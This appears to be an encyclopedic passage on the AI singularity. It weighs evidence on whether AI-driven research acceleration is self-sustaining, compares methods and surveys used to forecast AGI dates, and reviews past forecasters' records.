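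The likeness is therefore close for a fairly small group. Levandowski's church was a religion by any ordinary standard, at least on paper. Kurzweil is certain of his hope, and he expects the dead to return and the universe to awaken. This resembles a religion closely enough that the label is fair, even though he does not pray to anything. The resemblance is much weaker among people who mainly want cheap medicine and more growth. Being familiar with the ideas also does not imply believing them. When Geraci surveyed robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one book of the Moravec and Kurzweil kind, yet many people at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, told him they had never discussed such claims. The label hardly fits most researchers, since the median researcher surveyed gave explosive growth a 20 per cent chance, and few people hold a creed they consider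 that unlikely.

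## Whether AI research already speeds itself up enough

An intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next one, which researchers can try to measure. AI systems already write code, run experiments and choose between research ideas at the companies that build them, so the feedback loop exists, but its strength is disputed. In the most careful public estimate, from September 2026, the loop was too weak to keep accelerating by itself, though the margin was narrow and some inputs were guesses.

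### The 15 per cent test

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines progress as a self-sustaining acceleration if it would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of human researchers and chips. Lead author Tom Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The paper scores capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive, the acceleration at Anthropic would count as self-sustaining.

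The threshold follows from two estimates:

- When algorithms become twice as efficient, a model trained on the same chips gains about 4.5 points.
- Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so has the research effort behind it. To keep up the pace, effort has therefore had to double each time efficiency doubled.

The 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency must therefore double research productivity, or the next doubling will take longer than the last. A productivity gain of roughly 15 per cent per point is enough. This is the research equation's threshold, adapted to a period when people still do much of the research.

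To estimate the gain, the group compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a doubling every eight points, or about 9 per cent per point. Productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold to meet the test.

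### Measurements and guesses

| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained when efficiency doubles | about 4.5 | Measured from published models, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more computing |
| Growth of efficiency | 3 times a year | A 2024 estimate for the first stage of training; other estimates run from 1.5 to 10 |
| Growth of research effort | 3 times a year | Estimates of staff and chips; nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending |
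| Productivity gain in early 2025 | none | Inconclusive studies |
| Productivity gain in 2026 | 4 times | Anthropic engineers' own estimates |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent per point. Research also speeds up less than engineers do, because experiments need chips as well as people.

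But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the group believes the return has been rising. If a real fourfold gain had come entirely in the last nine of the 16 points, the recent rate would be about 15 per cent. The group therefore does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The figure for research effort may also be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI models that write code had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency is not, each unit of effort produces less progress than the calculation assumes, and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

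### How much progress a unit of research buys

In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated this return by asking how many times software performance doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Most of their figures come from Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index.

| Field | Doublings of performance per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
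| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the field closest to modern AI, but its estimated return of 1.4 could plausibly be anything from 0.8 to 2.4, and it comes from counting people who published papers. The figure in the last row is only a rough division of 28 per cent annual improvement by 7 per cent annual growth in the number of programmers and graduates. Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate because these figures leave out improvements made after training and abilities that earlier systems lacked. They thought each might double the return, and ended with a best guess of about 1 to 4.

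They were asking about a later stage, when AI does all the research. Progress then accelerates if the return is above 1. With a return of 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took a month, the next three would take about 19, 12 and 8 days. With a return of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

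The 15 per cent test uses the same return, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1. The table shows how the threshold changes with other published values and whether the reported productivity gains would meet it.

| Return to research | Gain needed per point | Is a fourfold gain enough (8.7% per point)? | Is a twofold gain enough (4.3% per point)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, low estimate for image recognition | 19% | No | No |
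| 1, the value in the test | 15% | No | No |
| 1.4, middle estimate for image recognition | 11% | No | No |
| 2.1, if efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7.3% | Yes | No |
| 4, top of the 2025 best guess | 3.8% | Yes | Barely |

Replacing one published estimate with another is enough to change the answer. The loop is still probably below the threshold, because most "yes" answers require both a high return and a productivity figure that its users distrust.

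Two obstacles could also weaken the loop once AI does the research. Experiments need chips, and training a new model takes months. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the computation that experiments and training runs need, so both could keep getting faster on the same hardware. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements help mainly at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, such improvements would eventually stop helping. Researchers may have looked for that kind of improvement only because they expected more chips every year, in which case a company short of chips could look for other kinds. Nobody has tested this at the frontier. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, expect a significant extra acceleration but warn that guesswork and subjective judgement strongly influence their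 results.

### Why acceleration need not reach infinity

A company that passed the 15 per cent test would reach a mathematical singularity only if it also met Ord's condition that the rounds of improvement shrink towards zero length fast enough.

Two imaginary companies show how much this matters. Both start with a capability of 2, and the first round at each takes six months. The first company squares its capability every round, and its rounds stay six months long. The second adds only 1 per round, but each round takes half as long as the last.

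| Time | Fixed rounds, capability squares | Halving rounds, capability rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 3 |
| 9 months | 4 | 4 |
| 1 hour before the end of the year | 4 | 15 |
| 1 year | 16 | infinite |
| 2 years | 65,536 | no value |
| 5 years | about 10³⁰⁸ | no value |

The second company completes infinitely many rounds in one year, but the first completes only ten in five years, so its capability would stay finite even if its gains were far larger.

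No real company could keep halving its rounds. Suppose instead that the second company's rounds stop shrinking at one week, and that every round raises capability by 10 per cent. Capability would grow by 21 per cent a year at first and about 140-fold a year once rounds last a week, and the growth rate would then hold steady. Ord regards very fast growth without a singularity as the default outcome of a strong feedback loop, because rounds can get much shorter but can hardly shrink to nothing.

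His result also limits what any measurement can show. If monthly growth rose by 10 percentage points every month, from 10 per cent to 20 to 30 and so on, capability would be finite at every date, although many people would take the first few months for the start of hyperbolic growth. A reading above the threshold this year cannot show how long the loop will stay there, and a later explosion is still possible if the reading is below it.

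Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, bases a similar threshold on the reproduction number used to study epidemics. In the paper, this number compares the further progress that each improvement brings with the rate at which research gets harder. When it is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. If it is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, those effects can grow by at most 50% per cycle, however much computing a company buys. If it is only slightly above 1, they grow so slowly that a company could cross the threshold well before anyone noticed.

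The industry as a whole may also pass the threshold when no single company does. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published papers, tools and departing staff. Neither would pass the threshold alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. A calculation based only on Anthropic could miss this.

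### A million researchers on one problem

Fully automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now build the most advanced models, according to a paper by Geoffrey Hinton and scientists from several AI companies, described in InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). In most models of the feedback loop, every doubling of this workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many of today's engineers it hired, because they would have to find, make and test each change, and some changes must wait for others.

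AI research is also hard to speed up by adding chips or researchers. Many calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs but do not make each run finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work and combine what they found. Tools such as simulators and software that coordinates teams of AI agents raise the limit on how many can work usefully at once. If the number of AI researchers grew tenfold a year but this limit only doubled, the useful workforce would eventually only double each year.

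Trammell distinguishes three outcomes. If the limit rises at least as fast as the workforce, the usual models are right. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than human ones, since they can start with identical knowledge and share every experiment log, which could bring a large one-time gain. But copies of today's AI models also share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion, but argues that historical data cannot settle whether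 or when it will happen, because past research usually had too few researchers rather than too few ways to use them.

One small experiment suggests that returns can fall quickly. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. This was a single run, and it tested the effect of spending more on agents rather than having more of them work side by side, so it supports Trammell only indirectly.

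### What the companies report about themselves

The companies know far more about the loop than anyone else, but nearly all of their figures are self-reported, and few of them measure research progress directly. Anthropic has published the most:

- **Code:** its engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- **Research decisions:** Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, beat human researchers at choosing what to do next 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.
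- **Research led by Claude:** in August 2026, Claude carried out 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development with people supervising only the general direction, up from about 1 per cent in early 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is useful preparation for research, but it does not require a new idea.

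An eightfold rise in lines of code could come with a much smaller rise in the pace of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review everything Claude writes, so human review has become the slow step.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI said in September 2026 that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. But Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took the systems four to eight hours. Systems that need help this often save researchers time but do not replace them.

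The technology writer Ramez Naam is sceptical. From such evidence, he estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, and in September he saw no sign that AI progress in general was accelerating. On the 15 per cent test, a loop that weak would multiply productivity by only about 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points, whereas Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. The smaller gain is close to the low end of METR's survey, so Naam's estimate is not extreme.

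Newer evidence from inside Anthropic has weakened his case. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but according to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, it has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report that used non-public data on Anthropic's internal progress. METR found that progress accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

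The METR report relies on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch's index, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and other work that AI agents do over many steps, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. If so, Anthropic's index may be a better measure of research ability than Epoch's, but a worse measure of AI capabilities in general.

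Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled because of AI, the loop could still be below the threshold. Let s be its strength as a fraction of what the test requires. Each step of progress then brings a further s steps, which bring s² more, and so on, for a total of

1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s)

A loop at half the strength needed to sustain itself eventually doubles the pace of progress, provided that staff and chips keep growing as before. At the 9 per cent estimate, s is about 0.56 and the pace levels off at about 2.3 times its original rate. Naam's estimate puts s between 0.1 and 0.2, which would raise the pace by at most a quarter. If METR is right about Anthropic, Naam's figure is too low for that company. But a doubling fits a loop at half strength about as well as it fits the first months of a self-sustaining one.

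Noahpinion also summarizes two arguments about what comes next. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but show that each unit of progress now takes more resources, which suggests that research is getting harder. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where in about three years models went from failing at long addition to solving famous problems. His comparison is strongest for work that a computer can check easily, such as making a program run faster, but judging a new way to train a model may take an expensive experiment. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up the easily checked work first, perhaps in a short spurt.

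Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks people should have believed what the companies said about their internal pace without needing the METR report. The report does fit the companies' earlier claims. But outside researchers who had seen the internal data could separate the effect of AI from that of extra computing, which the companies' published figures did not allow.

### The data that would settle it

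In the most useful experiment, a company would randomly give some of its research teams a new model and others the previous one, then measure how much more research the first group completed. Repeating this over several generations of models would show the gain per point directly and whether it was rising. No company has published such a trial.

Three kinds of company records would replace most of the guesses in the 15 per cent test: the computing used to train each model since 2024, the growth in algorithmic efficiency, and how research spending is divided among staff, experiments and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a cheap survey asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, computing is the bottleneck, and a large AI workforce would add less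 than one would expect from its size.

Trammell suggests testing the limit on parallel work by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period. If a thousand agents achieved little more than a hundred, and better coordination tools did not help, his slower outcomes would become more likely. Ord wants companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, especially the main stages of training. Hinton and his co-authors want governments to require reports on the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress and how companies divide their research spending. His co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity.

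The clearest sign that AI progress was sustaining its own acceleration would be progress that kept speeding up at a company whose staff and computing power had stopped growing. No leading company is likely to hold both fixed just to test this, but a shortage of chips or money could force one to.

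## How the date is estimated

Almost all forecasters estimate the date of the singularity indirectly, usually by dating something that would have to come first, such as AGI or a program that can replace a firm's software engineers or its researchers. They then have to assume how long self-improvement would take from there, which depends on the strength of the feedback loop.

The assumed time between human-level AI and superintelligence can matter as much as the date of human-level AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey of AI experts from 2012 and 2013. The median answer gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do most jobs at least as well as a typical person by some time between 2040 and 2050. The experts put the chance of superintelligence following within two years at only 10 per cent, and within thirty years at 75 per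 cent.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects a much shorter wait for superintelligence, counted from a less capable starting point, an automated programmer. According to Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the central dates in the group's December 2025 model are May 2031 for the automated programmer and July 2034 for superintelligence. Two people who both expect human-level machines in 2045 could therefore give dates for superintelligence that are decades apart.

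People also use "timelines" for different events. Mowshowitz notes that some mean the arrival of a system with particular abilities, some its first effects on the physical world, and others the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

### One survey, two dates 56 years apart

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, from answers given in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and the researchers' date was 2098.

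The two answers should be nearly the same, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why they would need another 56 years to do whole jobs. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is the order of the questions. In the earlier rounds, respondents to the second version first estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, including one they expected to be among the last to go, which may have brought the hardest cases to mind.

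The gap was even wider in the 2023 round, which put the dates at 2047 and 2116 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Someone who quotes only one of these dates can make the field sound excited (2047) or uninterested (2116).

A shared definition does not solve the problem either. In early October 2026, the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers and defined AGI for them as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 per cent thought such a system already existed, while 52 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll was small, but it suggests that researchers will still disagree about whether AGI has arrived long after some of them believe it has.

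### Matching computers to brains

The oldest serious method compares the speed of computers with that of the brain. Moravec set it out most clearly in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998):

1. The retina processes an image of about a million points ten times a second, and robot vision programs need about 100 instructions per point to do similar work. Matching the retina therefore takes about a billion instructions per second.
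2. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.
3. If computers keep getting cheaper at the usual rate, affordable machines will reach that speed in the 2020s.

The hardware forecast was very good. A high-end gaming graphics card from 2022 does roughly 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second, which is close to Moravec's figure, though he counted instructions, which are not quite the same as calculations. But this hardware did not produce a humanlike mind. The method estimates when the hardware will be ready and assumes that the right software will be ready at about the same time.

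Vinge relied largely on the same trend in 1993, when he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He knew that enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for three decades, so he also gave fixed dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It did not happen before 2005, and 2030 has not yet passed.

Ajeya Cotra updated the method in 2020 for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Training an AI model takes far more computing than running it, so she compared computers with the process that produced a brain's abilities. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, it does about 10²⁴ in its first thirty years, or about a billion seconds. Repeating all of evolution might take about 10⁴¹ calculations.

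The largest training runs passed the first figure several years ago. If they grew fivefold a year, they would take about 24 years to go from the first figure to the second. Cotra gave some weight to several such comparisons and arrived at a median of about 2050 for AI that transforms the economy. Two years later she moved it to about 2040. The biology had not changed, so the estimate evidently depended mostly on her judgement about which comparison to trust and how fast AI was improving.

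### Asking researchers and forecasters

Surveys collect many people's judgements, so they do not need a theory of the brain. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year when an event becomes 10, 50 or 90 per cent likely, and asks others how likely the event is by certain years. It then fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. Portfolio gives the dates from all four rounds for machines that are better and cheaper at every task.

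| Year of answers | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The predicted event came 27 years closer in eight years. The largest jump was between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the two, so many respondents were presumably reacting to the same few products rather than revising their estimates independently.

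AI Impacts sent the 2024 survey to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from. The 2042 date is newly published but does not reflect anything that has happened since December 2024. Researchers would probably give an earlier date today, but nobody has yet published newer answers that would confirm this. More generally, people who are good at building AI may have no special skill at predicting it.

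The Forecasting Research Institute tries to address that worry by asking specific questions of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasts, and then scoring their answers as events unfold. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates for AGI of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI under its definition, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a very high standard.

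Those dates are also conditional. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date *if that happens*. An expert with exactly these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40 per cent (half of 80) and would reach even odds some years later. News reports that leave out the condition make the panel sound more confident than it is.

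The dates are much earlier on Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers' forecasts. In late July 2026, about 1,800 people put the first "weakly general" AI in August 2028, and about 1,900 put the first general AI system in October 2032. To count as weakly general, a system must pass a text-based Turing test, do well at school mathematics and at puzzles about pronouns, and explore the first level of the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. A general system must pass a harder Turing test, score highly in programming and dozens of academic subjects, and assemble a model car from the instructions.

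Tests like these make a forecast much easier to score, but the date when AI passes them can differ from the date of the change people care about. Robots might stay too clumsy to build the car for years after AI had taken over AI research. A company might also have a system that could pass every test but see no reason to try it on Montezuma's Revenge.

### Extending the length of tasks

METR's method starts from what AI systems can do. Its researchers give a model tasks of widely varying length, mostly in software, and measure each task's length by how long it takes skilled people. The length at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts is called its time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this put systems from six years of progress on one scale, from a model that could barely write a coherent paragraph to one that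 could write complex programs. Human time makes a common scale possible where no single test could, because any test easy enough for the earliest model was too easy for the latest.

METR (2026) published revised estimates in January. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days, or six and a half months, since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

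To turn this into a date, a forecaster needs a starting length, a target and a doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting length)

In March 2026, METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview and measured its time horizon at 16 hours or more. If the horizon was exactly 16 hours at the start of April 2026, it has to grow 10.4-fold, or 3.4 doublings, to reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours). At four months per doubling, that would take 13.5 months, so AI systems would be able to do half of all month-long tasks by the middle of May 2027.

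| Doubling time | One work-month (167 hours) | One work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |

Changing the doubling time moves the first date by 14 months and the second by more than two years. The choice of success rate matters about as much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If that ratio held, requiring 80 per cent reliability would add 3.4 doublings, or more than a year at four months each. The delay would presumably be longer for a firm that wanted to dismiss its engineers, since it would want better than 80 per cent.

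The starting length is uncertain too. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Todd inferred a horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos, longer than any task in the collection. Starting from 40 hours would make every date based on a four-month doubling time about five months earlier.

The date depends most on whether the doubling time stays constant. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight-line, hyperbolic and other trends to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each trend predicted data that Epoch had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to models trained to reason at length before they answer. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, AI systems would reach the work-year in December 2027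 instead of July 2028, and the formula would give an infinite horizon in August 2029. If each later one took 10 per cent more time, they would reach the work-year in May 2029, and the formula would never give an infinite horizon.

An infinite horizon would mean only that a system succeeded at least half of the time, however long the task was. Nobody knows what finite horizon would be enough to replace an engineer, let alone start an intelligence explosion. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions, and a computer can check most of the answers, whereas much of a job is working out what the task is.

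Second Thoughts concluded in 2025 that METR's study was of little use for predicting when AGI would arrive, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That was a fair reading when the trend's doubling time was seven months. Now that it is 89 days, the trend no longer gives much reason to rule out AGI in the next few years, though it still does not give a date.

### How one group's date moved

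The AI Futures Project, which keeps revising its forecast in public, became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of an intelligence explosion in that year. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later because a forecast of this kind has a long tail of later dates. Many readers mistook 2027 for their central estimate. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, gives a similarly skewed forecast in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He puts the chance of AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge work at 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He also gives an even chance that AI would actually be doing half of that work less than ten years after reaching that capability.

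The group estimates dates for two precursors. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. An automated researcher (the group calls it a "Superhuman AI Researcher") is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast made | Event | Central date |
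|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 (the group's model) |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, previously late 2029) |
| August 2026 | Automated researcher | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Automated researcher | 2027 (all the authors) |

The rows give dates for different events, so they do not form a single series. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025 and has moved them earlier in every update since. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI in research before that point. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved that date earlier.

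By August the group had become dissatisfied with its main method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that they did not know what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If *u* is the speedup, they estimate how long *u* − 1 takes to double, since a speedup of 1 means no help. This method still requires a guess at the speedup an automated coder would have to provide. Suppose, for illustration, that AI made programmers three times as fast today and an automated coder would have to make them 33 times as fast. The excess over 1 would have to rise from 2 to 32, which is four doublings. At six months per doubling, the coder would arrive in two years.

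The November revision followed METR's report on Anthropic's internal progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the report's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attributed a 1.7-fold speedup to AI, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expected an automated researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much, and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Eleven months before this revision, the same input, help from AI before full automation, had pushed their date later.

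They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion. They also relied heavily on one company. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving some of its detailed estimates, and that METR's own team had some disagreements. Mowshowitz, who had already expected fast progress, put the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

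Better data would narrow the range but could not reduce it to a day. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) begins with von Foerster's Friday in November 2026 and replaces the smooth growth in such models with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Suppose that rounds of improvement take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on *on average*, so that the expected date is two years away. If the length of each round is as unpredictable as the wait for a radioactive atom to decay, the standard deviation is about 14 months, so even someone who knew the strength of the loop exactly could easily miss the date by a year. Although there are infinitely many rounds, the first few take up most of the time, so good and bad luck have little chance to cancel out.

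### The record of earlier dates

In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The same year, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both experts were badly wrong, but they had almost no measurements of progress to go on, so it is a little unfair to judge present-day forecasters by their record.

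Kurzweil has made far more predictions than either, and he has scored them himself. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. If the first two groups count as successes, he was right 86 per cent of the time.

Outside scorers were much less generous. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to assess a similar list, and they rated fewer than half the predictions true or mostly true. When he repeated this with the same book's predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half plainly false. Some of the gap comes from how strictly a scorer reads a sentence. For example, Kurzweil predicted in the book that by 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translated speech. Software that did this existed by then, but hardly anyone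 used it. Kurzweil has generally been better at predicting what would become possible than when people would start using it.

Kurzweil's most important prediction is still open. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, with $20,000 at stake, that a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. For years that date looked much too early, and the experts whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed expected human-level machines at least a decade later. It now falls between the two Metaculus dates. This counts in Kurzweil's favour, although it shows that other forecasters have moved towards his view rather than that he was right.

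Unlike Good's, many recent forecasts have expected progress to be slower than it was. In 2021 forecasters working with the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best model to solve about 13 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, but it solved 50 per cent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035, but AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute now says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

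Kokotajlo's record is better than most. In a 2021 essay, before ChatGPT existed, he described the AI of the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got nearly all of it right up to early 2025. Some of his misses were too cautious, such as expecting the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, when it did so in 2022. But Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, was Kokotajlo's co-author at the time. A good forecaster is also weaker evidence when picked from many after the results are known than when picked in advance.

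Moving forecast dates earlier seems sensible for benchmarks, since the recent errors are large and mostly underestimates of progress. The record for whole jobs is different. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, perhaps ten. AI did become very good at reading scans, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists. The error resembles the 56-year gap in the AI Impacts survey between when machines can do the individual tasks and when they can replace the person who does them all.

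Automating AI research is partly like passing a benchmark and partly like replacing a radiologist. Much of the work is code, which a computer can check, and the employers are AI companies that are eager to automate it. The pattern of underestimates is therefore more relevant to this precursor than to AGI in general. Forecasts of the further step to a singularity have no track record, because nobody has observed what follows such a precursor or how long it takes. Someone who correctly forecast the Olympiad result deserves some trust about next year's models, but not much about whether a machine beyond our understanding would come three years or thirty after an automated researcher.

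The AI Futures Project has at least made a claim that could soon be proved wrong. If 2027 ends without an automated researcher and nobody has held development back, its latest forecast will look clearly too early. But the forecast assumes no serious slowdown by governments or companies. If one happened, as several of the forecasters want, they would have no way to show that they had been right.

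## Whether wishing for it distorts judgement

Someone who hopes to escape death through technology has a motive to expect the singularity soon, whatever the measurements show. Some critics dismiss the belief on these grounds. They argue that people believe in the singularity because it consoles them, either by easing their fear of death or by satisfying their wish to live at the most important moment in history.

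### Where a belief comes from

In this simple form, the argument commits the genetic fallacy by rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the benzene molecule's ring shape while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves. Sigmund Freud avoided this mistake, although he thought that religion grew out of wishes. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), he called a belief an illusion if a wish plays a large part in it, and he added that illusions can come true, as occasionally happens when a poor girl imagines that a prince will marry her.

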